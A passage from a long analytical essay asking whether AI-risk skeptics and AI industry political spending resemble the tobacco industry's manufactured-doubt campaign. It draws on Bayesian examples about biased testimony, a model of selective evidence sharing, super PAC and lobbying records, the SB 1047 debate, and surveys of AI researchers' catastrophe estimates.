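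Aikin (2025), in *Three Puzzles with Ad Hominem Arguments*, accepts that attacks on a speaker can be relevant but advises against them when other evidence is available. People tend to find such an attack relevant when it targets an opponent and unfair when it targets an ally. He compares them to sports fans, who see more fouls by the other team.

### The speaker's word and the speaker's argument

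How much a financial tie matters depends on what the skeptic is asking people to rely on. Aikin writes that when listeners have only a speaker's word, they need to think him competent, sincere and fair. A conflict of interest is a reason to doubt his fairness, and listeners should ideally look for confirmation elsewhere before accepting what he says.

An argument is different because the speaker gives reasons that other people can examine. If the conclusion follows from the premises, it follows no matter who pays the speaker. Someone who fully understands the argument and has checked its facts has little more to learn from the speaker's work history.

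Skeptics of AI risk rely on both testimony and argument. Suppose that a company's chief scientist says that tests on an unreleased model turned up nothing dangerous. Outsiders cannot see the tests and have only his word, so his financial tie to the company matters a great deal. It also matters if he says that after thirty years in the field he doesn't believe AI will escape human control. But LeCun and Zador's claim that machines will not want to dominate because they did not evolve is an argument. Critics can answer it without knowing anything about LeCun's employer, for example by replying that a machine might seek power as a means to some other goal. The same goes for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that nobody can calculate the odds of an event that has never happened.

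Aikin describes several situations in which a speaker's interests matter even though he has given an argument. A long technical argument can look more rigorous than it is, and a reader who cannot follow every step is partly trusting the author. Many arguments also depend on what the author has left out. Young people carrying book bags on a campus are probably students, but that conclusion is much weaker if they are all wearing visitor badges. An arguer with a reason to leave out the badges needs more checking than one without. Finally, someone who would profit from a policy and would not suffer if it failed may accept weaker evidence than the people it would affect.

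Few people who hear that "there is little scientific evidence that AI could cause mass casualties" have read the research, so most are trusting the speaker to have searched fairly and left out nothing important. A legislator will be in this position for most technical claims. The sensible response is to ask an expert with no financial tie to check the argument. This takes longer than looking up who funds the skeptic, but it can show whether the skeptic is right.

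### A worked example

Probability theory can be used to calculate how much less weight a biased speaker's claims deserve. The numbers here are invented to illustrate the pattern.

Take a listener who thinks there is a 50 percent chance that AI catastrophic risk is serious. She hears an expert express doubt about it. She should ask how likely the expert was to express doubt if the risk is serious, and how likely if it is not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, then gives her new probability. If a is the chance of hearing the statement when the risk is serious, b is the chance of hearing it when it is not, and p is her starting probability, the rule is:

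new probability = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

When she starts at 50 percent, this comes to a / (a + b).

An independent expert expresses doubt with probability 0.2 if the risk is serious and 0.8 if it is not. A listener who starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that the risk is serious lowers her estimate to 20 percent after hearing his doubt. An expert with a financial interest in reassuring people expresses doubt with probability 0.85 if the risk is serious and 0.95 if it is not, so his doubt lowers her estimate only to about 47 percent. The table also shows her estimate if each expert warns about the risk instead.

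| What the listener hears | Probability if the risk is serious | Probability if it is not | Her belief, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent expert expresses doubt | 0.20 | 0.80 | 20% |
| Interested expert expresses doubt | 0.85 | 0.95 | 47% |
| Interested expert warns | 0.15 | 0.05 | 75% |
| Independent expert warns | 0.80 | 0.20 | 80% |

The ratio of the two probabilities determines how strong a statement is as evidence. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, explain that when the ratio is one, the listener was equally likely to hear the statement either way, so it should not change her mind at all. The interested expert's ratio is 0.85 to 0.95, which is close to one. She was almost as likely to hear his doubts either way, so she learns almost nothing from them.

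This supports giving the skeptic's word less weight, or even setting it aside, but not believing the opposite. The listener ends at 47 percent, slightly below where she began. For the doubt to push her above 50 percent, the expert would have to be more likely to express it when the risk is serious than when it is not. Hahn and colleagues point out that people should treat a liar's word this way, as a sign that the reverse is probably true. But a biased speaker usually says the same thing whether or not the risk is serious.

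Paying skeptics to cast doubt on a risk could be evidence of danger if companies did so mainly when their own tests had alarmed them. But a company that wants to avoid regulation has a reason to play down the risk whatever its test results, so this inference requires evidence of what the company privately knows.

The interested expert's numbers are close to what we would get if one in five company experts spoke as freely as an independent one and the other four expressed doubt no matter what they thought. The chance of hearing doubt would then be 0.84 if the risk is serious and 0.96 if it is not. Even if the expert who speaks freely were never wrong, the listener could not tell him from the other four, so hearing doubt would lower her probability that the risk is serious only from 50 percent to 44. Hahn and colleagues make the general point that evidence from a partly reliable source can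 change a belief only so far, however strong the evidence is. A skeptic with a financial tie can escape this limit by giving people an argument or data that they can check without trusting him.

In the same example, if the expert's financial tie is hidden, a listener who thinks the expert is independent will lower her estimate to 20 percent when it should have stayed near 47 percent. That is a good reason to demand disclosure even from honest experts, so that listeners can decide for themselves how much to discount the testimony.

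How large the discount should be depends on how strong the bias is, which nobody seems to have measured for opinions about AI catastrophe. A listener who considered company experts fairly candid might put their chance of expressing doubt at 0.5 if the risk is real and 0.9 if it isn't. Hearing them express doubt would then lower her estimate of the chance that the risk is real from 50 to 36 percent. Someone who makes the charge will probably assume more bias than someone who rejects it. They then disagree about the second step of the argument, which better evidence could in principle settle.

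Adding more skeptics with a financial interest provides less evidence than it might seem. If ten of them had each judged the matter separately, their combined doubts would lower the listener's estimate from 50 percent to about 25 percent, which is less than one independent expert would lower it. If a company had picked all ten because they were skeptical, she would learn little from their number, which would depend mainly on the company's budget.

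### Speakers who warn against their own interest

The same reasoning makes some speakers with a financial interest unusually believable. In the example, an expert who profits from reassurance warns only 15 percent of the time when the risk is serious and 5 percent of the time when it is not. Because his warnings are three times as likely when the danger is real, hearing one raises the listener's estimate that the risk is serious from 50 percent to 75, almost as much as a warning from the independent expert would.

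If the interested expert almost never gave a false alarm, and the 5 percent fell to 1 percent, his warning would raise her estimate even further, to 94 percent. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers 1998) applies a model by Calvert to foreign policy and argues that biased advisers are useful for this reason. When an adviser who normally favors a policy unexpectedly recommends against it, that alerts the leader to its dangers in a way that a neutral adviser cannot.

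But all this holds only if the warning goes against the speaker's interest. If warning also brings him benefits such as attention, investment or rules that hurt his competitors, he may do it whether or not the danger is real. The listener might not know whether he would. The next table shows how quickly her belief falls back toward 50 percent as she becomes more suspicious that he would have warned anyway.

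| Chance that he would warn regardless of the facts | Her belief after his warning |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| 10% | 62% |
| 25% | 56% |
| 50% | 52% |
| Certain | 50% |

A 10 percent suspicion that the speaker is warning for profit removes about half of the warning's effect. The warning was persuasive because it was rare, and even a few speakers who warn for profit make it much less rare. It therefore matters whether AI companies profit from such warnings. If they do, the warnings lose their special weight, but by the same logic they do not become evidence that AI is safe.

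### How real results can mislead

Listeners can also form false beliefs when every scientist involved is unbiased. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) uses a computer model of the tobacco companies' methods to examine how this could happen.

The scientists in the model are comparing two treatments. They all know that Treatment A works half the time. Treatment B works slightly more often, say 55 percent of the time, but the scientists know only that it is either a little better or a little worse than A. Each scientist starts with a random level of confidence that B is better. In every round, the scientists who lean toward B try it a fixed number of times, share the results with the colleagues they are connected to, and revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Those who lean toward A use A, which produces no new evidence about B. The process usually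 ends when all the scientists are at least 99 percent sure that B is better, though sometimes they all give up on B.

The model also has policy makers, who run no experiments. They start with 25 percent confidence in B on average, and learn from some or all of the scientists. A propagandist wants the policy makers to prefer A. He sees every scientist's results and passes on only those in which B happened to do badly. This is selective sharing, and everything he passes on is true.

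A made-up example shows how much damage he can do in one round. Twenty scientists each try B ten times. Together they record 110 successes and 90 failures, as we would expect if B works 55 percent of the time. By bad luck, B does worse than A's usual rate in five of the studies, which total 18 successes and 32 failures. In the model, only the difference between successes and failures matters. Each extra success multiplies by 11/9 the odds that B is better, and each extra failure divides those odds by 11/9.

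| What a policy maker hears | Successes minus failures | Confidence that B is better, starting from 25% |
|---|---|---|
| All twenty studies | +20 | 95% |
| Only the propagandist's five | −14 | 2% |
| Ten typical studies, plus the propagandist's five | −4 | 13% |
| All twenty, plus the propagandist's five | +6 | 53% |

In the third row, the policy maker listens to half of the scientists directly and still ends up further from the truth than he began. In the last row, he has heard every result, but hearing five of them twice leaves him close to undecided.

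Weatherall and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for each setting. Under many settings, the scientists settled on the truth while the policy makers became nearly certain of the falsehood. When the researchers stopped policy makers from counting the same result twice, the propagandist had less influence, especially over policy makers who listened to many scientists, but the pattern was similar.

The propagandist depends on studies that come out wrong by chance. When B works 55 percent of the time, a study with ten trials makes it look worse than A about 26 percent of the time. This falls to about 13 percent with 100 trials and to less than once in a thousand studies with 1,000 trials. Large studies therefore leave him little to share, as do large effects. More scientists can help him, though, if policy makers still listen to the same number, because the additional scientists mostly supply him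 with more mistaken results. A long scientific debate also helps him when he influences policy makers more than the scientists do, because it gives him more time.

Weatherall and colleagues also let the propagandist run his own experiments and publish only the ones that suited him. His best strategy was to make the studies as small as possible. With enough money for 1,000 trials, he could run 1,000 studies of one trial each and publish only the 450 or so in which B failed. But experiments are expensive, and people may discount them once they learn who paid. Sharing other scientists' results is cheaper and harder to detect, and it can work better when the field is large and the problem is difficult.

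Even a well-meaning journalist can slow policy makers' progress toward the truth. In another version of the model, policy makers got all their news from a journalist who reported one result for each side in every round. The results in B's favor were stronger on average, so the policy makers still moved toward the truth, but often much more slowly than when the journalist reported everything or chose results at random.

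Weatherall and colleagues acknowledge that a model like this cannot prove that selective sharing delayed action on smoking. Its policy makers are also rather gullible, since they never ask why one person keeps sending them unfavorable results about B. A shrewder policy maker would know that a lobbyist in a large field can always find a few favorable studies, and would learn little from them. Weatherall and colleagues suggest that people might adjust for filtered evidence in this way, but caution that some reasonable-looking ways of discounting unreliable sources can permanently polarize a community.

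Much of the debate about AI catastrophe is also unlike a medical trial. Whether a machine would want power is partly a conceptual question, so repeating an experiment will not settle it. The model fits better where researchers test AI systems for deception or dangerous skills, because results can vary between tests. A company could send legislators only the tests in which its system behaved well, and a campaign group could send them only the alarming ones.

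### Whom to blame

In the model, the scientists whose studies favored A did the same experiments as everyone else and reported what they found. The propagandist used their work without their help, so blaming them would make no sense.

The tobacco industry's committee supported Wilhelm Hueper, a researcher at the National Cancer Institute who showed that asbestos causes lung cancer. His findings were correct and could save asbestos workers' lives. Cigarette makers liked them because they gave the industry something else to blame for the disease, and quoting them selectively could help sell cigarettes.

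If honest skeptics withheld reassuring results about AI so that companies could not use them, as some critics may want, other researchers would see a distorted record too. Scientists already tend to leave negative results unpublished, and Weatherall and colleagues note that this biases the evidence available to everyone. They suggest other remedies. Policy makers could consult more scientists, funders could pay for a few large studies instead of many small ones, and researchers could combine their small studies before publishing them.

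Whoever chooses which research to pass on is responsible for selective sharing. To accuse an AI company of this, a critic would need to know what research the company had seen as well as what it passed on. The company's grants and shareholdings would help explain why it might want to mislead people, but they would not show that it had.

A skeptic can also be selective himself, citing only the studies that support his view. Readers can detect this by comparing his citations with the published research, whether or not he has ever taken company money.

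## Whether AI companies and investors run an organized campaign to play down risk

The cigarette makers agreed on a common policy, hired one public relations firm to carry it out and paid for it together. People who say the AI industry is using the tobacco playbook usually mean that something similar is happening now, so they need evidence of a campaign as well as evidence about individual skeptics.

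AI companies and their investors spend large sums on politics. Some of the money goes to ordinary lobbying over what a law would cost or whether it would work, and some goes to telling the public that AI is good for jobs or for the country. Paid denial would instead mean funding claims that AI catastrophic risk is not real, or that the evidence for it is too weak to act on. Cigarette makers lobbied, advertised and denied the danger at the same time. Since most industries lobby and advertise, only the denial would make the AI industry resemble tobacco in particular.

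### Influence tactics in 100 news articles

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, tried to catalog the industry's tactics. Regulatory capture is a state in which regulators or rules come to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. Drawing partly on research about tobacco, oil and drug companies, they listed 27 mechanisms that can lead to it, in five categories:

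- direct influence on policy, such as lobbying and political donations
- conflicting involvement, such as officials taking jobs at companies they used to regulate
- market influence, such as setting technical standards without outsiders
- elusion of law, which includes ignoring laws and interpreting them conveniently
- influence over knowledge and public discussion, such as funding research or running media campaigns

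The researchers then looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles. Twenty-five came from their own collection. The other 75 were Reuters stories from between October 2023 and March 2025, around the time of the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the negotiations over the European Union's AI Act. The researchers found 249 instances, most often of influence over public discussion and evasion of the law.

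In 49 of the articles they also found arguments that people used to justify the behavior, which they call narratives. The most common, in 16 articles, was that regulation stifles innovation. Complaints about red tape appeared in 15, followed by appeals to the national interest and then to competitiveness, which appeared in 12.

None of the 11 recurring narratives is a denial that AI could cause a catastrophe. The closest, the argument that technology should mature before governments regulate it, was rare. One of the 27 mechanisms, "undermining risks/harms," covers companies that hide or minimize dangers, but it applies to every kind of harm, including bias and loss of privacy. Another mechanism is hyping what AI can do, which would tend to make a catastrophe sound more plausible.

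Birhane and colleagues write that their descriptive study doesn't measure how much capture occurs or whether the tactics changed any regulation. The counts also depend heavily on which articles the researchers read. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles from their own collection but in only 3 percent of the Reuters stories. Two people labeled each article. Before they discussed their differences, they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35.

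The study is also limited as evidence of bad faith, because it treats "regulation stifles innovation" as a way to rationalize capture whether or not the speaker believed it and whether or not it was true of the rule in question. Some rules do stifle innovation. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* likens AI companies' techniques to those of Big Tobacco, Big Pharma and Big Oil. The comparison is fair for lobbying and hiring former officials, but the comparison with tobacco is damning mainly because tobacco companies denied a deadly harm, and the study did not find such denial among the common arguments.

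### Leading the Future and Build American AI

The articles in the study predate Leading the Future, the industry's most prominent political effort. It is a super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but must report its donors. It launched in August 2025 with about $100 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna are also among the biggest donors. The group wants light regulation and a single national set of AI rules that would override state laws.

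That fall it set up a nonprofit, Build American AI, to run policy advertisements. The nonprofit does not have to name its donors. By the end of August 2026 it had about $50 million in cash and was starting a campaign in favor of data centers, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026).

In public, the two groups have talked mostly about China, jobs and the difficulty of complying with many different state rules. Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, who lead the super PAC, attacked New York's RAISE Act, which requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. They objected to the law's effects, saying that laws like it would hold the country back and help China "win the global race for AI leadership," according to Newsio's *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat* (2025). In a separate $10 million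 campaign for a national policy, Build American AI bought television and online ads and planned 10,000 calls to lawmakers' offices in one week, Newsio's *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing uniform national policy* (2025) reported.

Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* describes Build American AI ads, costing $500,000 to $600,000, that asked people for their contact details to help the industry "beat China." The group then presented the 500,000 or more people who signed up as grassroots supporters. In some of the ads, the group seemed to favor regulation, telling viewers that "Congress must act now." But neither it nor its affiliates had explained in any detail what a national standard should contain, and they had supported efforts to overturn state laws.

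Other messages were harder to trace to their sponsor. In May 2026 the journalist Taylor Lorenz, who had received one of the offers herself, reported in *WIRED* that marketing agencies were offering influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video to spread Build American AI's message about China. The newsletter Obsolete, whose author is a critic of the industry, quotes her account. A staff member at one agency told her that the goal was to shift public debate subtly by presenting China's progress in AI as a serious risk to Americans' safety and well-being. Voters who fear Chinese AI might want American companies to move faster, which would suit the donors, but the reported pitch included no claim that advanced AI is safe.

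The two groups came closer to denial when they attacked people who warn of catastrophe. When they announced Build American AI, Moffatt and Vlasto promised to "expose and challenge the misinformation being spread by ideological groups" (Axios, *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda*, 2025). They did not specify which claims were false. Lorenz and Tyler Johnston, of the watchdog group the Midas Project, later connected Build American AI to two accounts on X, "Doomers are dumb" and "John Doomer." The second presented itself as a militant opponent of AI and posted a picture of an assault rifle. Johnston also found that Build American AI had paid a contractor that used AI-generated "journalists" to smear the industry's critics. Leading the Future replied that a vendor had used the platform without its knowledge and that it had ended the relationship.

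If Build American AI was behind both accounts, it was paying to make people who fear an AI catastrophe look stupid or dangerous. That would be dishonest and could lead the public to take the risk less seriously. But John Hill's firm chose a different method for the cigarette makers, relying on skeptical scientists rather than personal attacks. No reporting so far shows that either AI group has recruited scientists to call catastrophe unlikely or paid for research that supports that view.

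Andreessen has publicly dismissed the danger, yet the groups he funds mostly avoid the subject. The groups may have concluded that voters would not believe them.

### The attack on Alex Bores and the 2026 elections

Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, in the 2026 Democratic primary for a seat in Congress. In *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one of his supporters complained that the group's attack ads avoided AI safety because its position on it was "wildly unpopular." Another committee attacked Bores for having worked at the data company Palantir.

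Spending against Bores helped defeat him in June, despite about $15 million from Public First, a rival network with backing from Anthropic. But the nominee, Micah Lasher, also supported the RAISE Act. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) pointed out that he had co-sponsored it. He also supported a moratorium on building data centers.

Such spending may have been meant to frighten other legislators. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, traces the method to the cryptocurrency industry, which built a huge fund to punish candidates who wanted to regulate it and reward those who might help. A legislator who sees $8 million spent against a colleague may decide to leave AI alone. That would delay regulation without persuading anyone that AI is safe, so the tactic does not depend on creating doubt about the risks.

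The spending did not work well in the November elections. By late October, Sledge calculated, only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent most of its general election money on safe seats, where its candidates would probably have won anyway, and finished with just over $20 million. Committees linked to it put $4.8 million behind Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, according to Stan. (White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counted nearly $4.1 million in AI money.) Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline." Laurie Buckhout, whom Leading the Future had helped in her primary, lost in North Carolina. On the same night, voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

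The results do not show what the donors intended, because an attempt to mislead can fail. They also show little about what voters think of catastrophic risk. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a campaign finance watchdog, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people despise data centers and AI systems that nobody asked for.

### OpenAI's denial

OpenAI denies any corporate role in this campaign. In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (June 1, 2026), the company wrote that it had given no money to any super PAC, that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity, and that it neither directs Leading the Future nor has "visibility into their operations."

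*Obsolete* collects the evidence on the other side. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, took part in early conversations about the need to shape industry-friendly policies, and *WIRED* reported that he "helped set up" the super PAC, Leading the Future. Lehane says he is not involved in its daily work and has given it no feedback since it launched. In June, Nathan Leamer, the executive director of Build American AI, referred to OpenAI as a funder in a text message to a journalist. OpenAI again denied this. Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist in Washington, wrote that congressional offices routinely say "OpenAI wants" and then describe what Leading the Future wants.

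OpenAI may be telling the truth about its own money and still understating its connection to the group, since its president funded it and its chief lobbyist helped start it. Kasten's remark is good evidence of how people in Congress see the group, which matters for its influence, but not of who directs it.

Some OpenAI employees objected to the connection. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) draws on internal messages to describe how they pressured Brockman. Brockman told staff he had no plans to give a second $25 million and called the matter "so much of a distraction," according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

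### What companies and investors said against SB 1047

The 2024 fight over California's SB 1047 is a better test of whether the industry denies the risk, because the bill was specifically about catastrophe and gave anyone who wanted to deny that one could happen a good reason to do so. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and be able to shut a model down. The state could have sued a developer whose failure to take reasonable care led to mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

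| Opponent or critic | Main objection | What the objection disputed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Rules for the most advanced AI should be federal, and a state law would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California | The remedy |
| Meta | Liability for what other people do with a model would discourage companies from releasing models openly | The remedy |
| Anthropic, before amendments | The state should hold companies responsible for harm and not dictate safety practices in advance | The remedy |
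| Andreessen Horowitz | The bill would hurt start-ups and open models | The remedy |
| Y Combinator, which funds start-ups | Developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse | The remedy, inaccurately |
| Fei-Fei Li, cofounder of World Labs | The bill would penalize developers and harm university research | The remedy |
| Yann LeCun, then at Meta | The bill rested on an illusion of existential risk | The risk |

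In OpenAI's letter, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued for federal rules partly because advanced AI affects national security, which implies that the technology isn't harmless. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, replied that Kwon had not criticized any of its provisions. OpenAI may simply have wanted no state law, but it said so openly. After legislators amended the bill, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Governor Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

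The warning about jail was the most misleading of these objections. Under the draft Y Combinator attacked, a developer risked prosecution for perjury only by knowingly lying to the state, and legislators later removed even that provision. The warning could mislead founders about the law, but not about the dangers of AI. People who spread it after Wiener had corrected it were repeating a refuted claim, as the tobacco industry habitually did, but they were exaggerating the burden of regulation.

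LeCun disputed the risk, and his post on X helped his employer's side. But he had held this view for years and was open about working for Meta. Meta's own objections concerned liability and open release.

Martin Casado made the more general demand that governments wait for evidence of marginal risk. He was questioning both how dangerous AI is and whether governments should act yet.

### Ordinary politics and its limits

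Defenders of the companies can say that most of this is normal politics. Officials need to know what a rule would cost, and the companies that have to follow it often know best. Many businesses prefer one national law to a different law in every state. Someone can also believe that AI might kill millions of people and still think a particular bill is badly written, as Anthropic's first response to SB 1047 shows. Both sides also spend money on politics. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in political donations from AI companies and their leaders, including money from Anthropic, which wants stronger safeguards. Though critical, the report describes the donors as making "an open effort" to elect candidates who will advance their policies.

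Openness is the strongest part of the defense. A legislator who gets a letter from OpenAI knows who wrote it and can discount it accordingly, but someone watching a paid TikTok video about China may not know that an AI lobbying group wanted it made. The defense therefore applies to most of the SB 1047 lobbying and the super PAC's reported donations, but not to hidden sponsorship or to calling people recruited through half a million dollars of advertising a grassroots movement. Transformer correctly notes that every policy group spins its work, but that does not make these tactics honest.

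The campaign for a national standard resembles the tobacco industry's tactics more closely than the advertising does. Birhane and colleagues include legal preemption, the use of a higher law to block lower ones, among those tactics. If Congress overrode state AI laws and then failed to pass a substantial law, the companies would avoid regulation for years without having to dispute any science. Leading the Future offers so few details that it is hard to tell whether its donors want that outcome or a real national law. A draft bill with enforceable safety requirements would be good evidence that they want a real law.

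An organized, well-funded campaign opposes strict AI regulation, but the AI industry as a whole does not run it. Nearly all the big cigarette makers joined the 1953 plan, whereas AI companies are split, and Anthropic helps fund Leading the Future's main opponent. If a frontier company told the public there was nothing to fear, a competitor would soon contradict it.

A campaign to make the public doubt something has to reach the public, even if the plans behind it are secret. Newspaper readers saw the tobacco industry's "Frank Statement" in January 1954, some forty years before historians could study the memos behind it. Critics can argue that an AI company could have a similar plan in its files, like the one that the American Petroleum Institute's group drafted in 1998. Paid denial of AI catastrophe would still have to appear in advertisements, testimony or articles, even if the sponsor stayed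 hidden. The best place to look is probably among commentators who seem independent, because the influencer deals show that Build American AI was willing to pay for messages that did not look like its own.

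## Consensus, private knowledge and a harm that has not happened yet

Even if an AI company were caught secretly paying commentators to say that catastrophe is impossible, the comparison with tobacco would be incomplete. Outside scientists had linked cigarettes to cancer before the industry organized its denials, and some of the companies' own researchers thought the link was probably real. People who argue about the comparison disagree most about whether either of these things is true of AI.

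Judge Kessler's reasoning about the cigarette makers implies that a company can manufacture doubt about a risk scientists are still debating, if it does not believe its own denials. But an accuser who cannot point to a consensus needs much better evidence of what the company privately believes.

### The evidence when denial began

Doctors were already treating people for lung cancer when the cigarette makers published their "Frank Statement" in 1954. Global warming is a closer parallel to AI. The Global Climate Coalition formed in 1989, six years before the United Nations' climate panel announced that it had detected a human effect on the climate, so the coalition was disputing a harm that still lay mostly in the future. Casper and colleagues quote Oreskes and Conway's observation that early research on warming and the ozone hole predicted damage before anyone had detected it, and that these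 predictions were part of the reason scientists looked for it.

So people can manufacture doubt about a harm that has not happened yet. But climate scientists in 1989 had a mechanism they could test in a laboratory, and separate groups of modelers got similar answers from it. Nobody has an equation that turns an AI model's size or test scores into a probability that it will escape human control. Baum expected less agreement about AI than about the climate because forecasts about AI have to rest on ideas about intelligence, which are much harder to pin down than basic physics.

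| | Smoking, 1954 | Warming, 1989 | AI catastrophe, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had anyone observed the harm? | Yes, in patients | Not clearly | No |
| Main evidence | Patient studies, animal experiments | Physics, temperature records, climate models | Arguments, tests of existing models, expert estimates |
| Did experts agree? | Increasingly, with a consensus by 1964 at the latest | Largely, on the mechanism | No |
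| Who had most of the expertise? | Scientists outside the industry | Mostly scientists outside the industry | Mostly people who build AI |

### What AI researchers told the surveys

Katja Grace leads the best-known surveys of AI researchers at AI Impacts, a research organization in Berkeley. The latest survey took place in 2024, and its results came out in 2026. Alexander reports that it covered 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, who had presented papers at big AI conferences. More than half gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species." Seventy-two percent wanted the field to prioritize safety research more.

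AI Impacts asks almost the same questions each time, according to its *FAQ*. In 2023, it randomly gave each person one of three versions of the extinction question. One was about future advances in AI in general, another only about people's inability to control advanced AI, and the third about the next 100 years. The median answer was 5 percent for two versions and 10 percent for the other.

The 2024 result of "more than half" may be a small rise from 2023 or none at all. For 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance, depending on the wording. Alexander thinks the numbers would probably be higher today, and he may be right. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a newer survey favored slowing or stopping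 frontier AI development. But that is an opinion about policy, and a researcher might hold it out of concern about jobs or cyberattacks.

These numbers do not amount to a consensus that AI will cause a catastrophe. Someone who puts the chance at 10 percent thinks it will probably not happen. A skeptic who calls catastrophe unlikely agrees with most of the researchers in the 2023 survey, and even one who puts the chance below 10 percent shares that view with a large minority of the field. But a skeptic who says that no serious scientist worries about extinction is wrong.

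### Objections to the surveys

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected several researchers' complaints about the 2023 round of these surveys. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He said that many were written from the point of view of people who expect doom, and that some required respondents to assume that machines would eventually outperform humans at every task. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam regretted taking part because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell, of the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out that AI Impacts had not invited authors from the main conferences on AI ethics.

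Critics also questioned the funding of AI Impacts, which has received money from Open Philanthropy and other backers of effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity. AI Impacts replies that it has little reason to please anyone because such funding is easy to find, and that much of the money went to paying respondents $50 each to reduce bias. This is a fair point about incentives, but a critic of industry funding would also check the methods before accepting it from a tobacco researcher.

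The survey's methods are fairly good. AI Impacts wrote to every author it could reach from six leading publication venues, about 20,000 people, and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress." About 15 percent took the survey. Roughly 95 percent of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people can have quit over the questions about extinction. Only about 10 percent said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had given the subject little or no thought gave the same median estimate, 5 percent, as everyone else.

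People who worry about AI may still have been more likely to reply. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, gave an example in the comments on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*. If worried researchers were three times as likely to reply, and 40 percent of replies gave at least a 10 percent chance, the true share would be about 20 percent. The same assumption would cut the 2024 figure from half to a quarter. Among 100 researchers, 25 worried ones who are three times as likely to reply would send as many replies as the other 75. A bias that large seems unlikely, given AI Impacts' checks. But the check on people who had thought little about the subject concerns the 5 percent median, so it does not settle how many researchers would say 10 percent or more.

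Another survey gave a very different impression. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,260 researchers in the summer of 2024. When they asked the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3.4 percent of the answers concerned existential risk, compared with 10.6 percent for malicious use and 8.8 percent for misinformation. Adding every answer about alignment and control, advanced AI, safety in general or human disempowerment brings the total to 12 percent at most. Only 9 percent of respondents thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits.

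O'Donovan and colleagues call their result a corrective to the focus on long-term, speculative risks. It does correct the idea that most AI researchers worry greatly about extinction, but it doesn't contradict Grace's survey, because the two surveys asked different questions. A researcher can give extinction a 10 percent chance and still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. AI Impacts also considers the O'Donovan survey's methods weaker, citing a response rate of 4 percent. That is the share of invited researchers whose answers O'Donovan and colleagues analyzed. They report a rate of 7.6 percent, which matches the number of people who started the survey.

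AI Impacts admits that its question about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" combines outcomes that respondents may see very differently. Some of their written comments suggest that many did not have literal extinction in mind. Headlines about a 5 percent chance of human extinction therefore went further than the data.

### The dispute over acting before proof

Narayanan and Kapoor object to the estimates themselves as well as the wording, because they think any probability of AI catastrophe is meaningless without past cases. An insurer can price fire coverage because many houses have burned. There is no similar record for AI catastrophe, so nobody can check a 10 percent estimate against how often it has happened.

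Survey research gives the skeptics some support. AI Impacts discusses a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues in which people read examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, before giving estimates in the form "1 in X." Asked this way, people gave probabilities of extinction almost a million times lower. AI Impacts replies that only one study has found this, and that researchers who have thought hard about advanced AI give numbers similar to or slightly higher than those of researchers who have not. That makes it less likely that "5 percent" is a slip by people who meant a tiny number, but it does not show that 5 percent is right. AI Impacts itself calls experts' predictions inconsistent and unreliable.

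Forecasts about AI's abilities are easier to check than forecasts of extinction, but experts disagree about both. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in its panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. The great majority of the forecasts fell far short of the claims of AI company heads about imminent superintelligence, so a skeptic in 2025 could reasonably have cited the panel as evidence that the companies exaggerated.

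AI Impacts answers more generally that a government holding off on regulation is also acting on a guess about the future, and that if it ignores the guesses of thousands of researchers, it will rely on someone else's.

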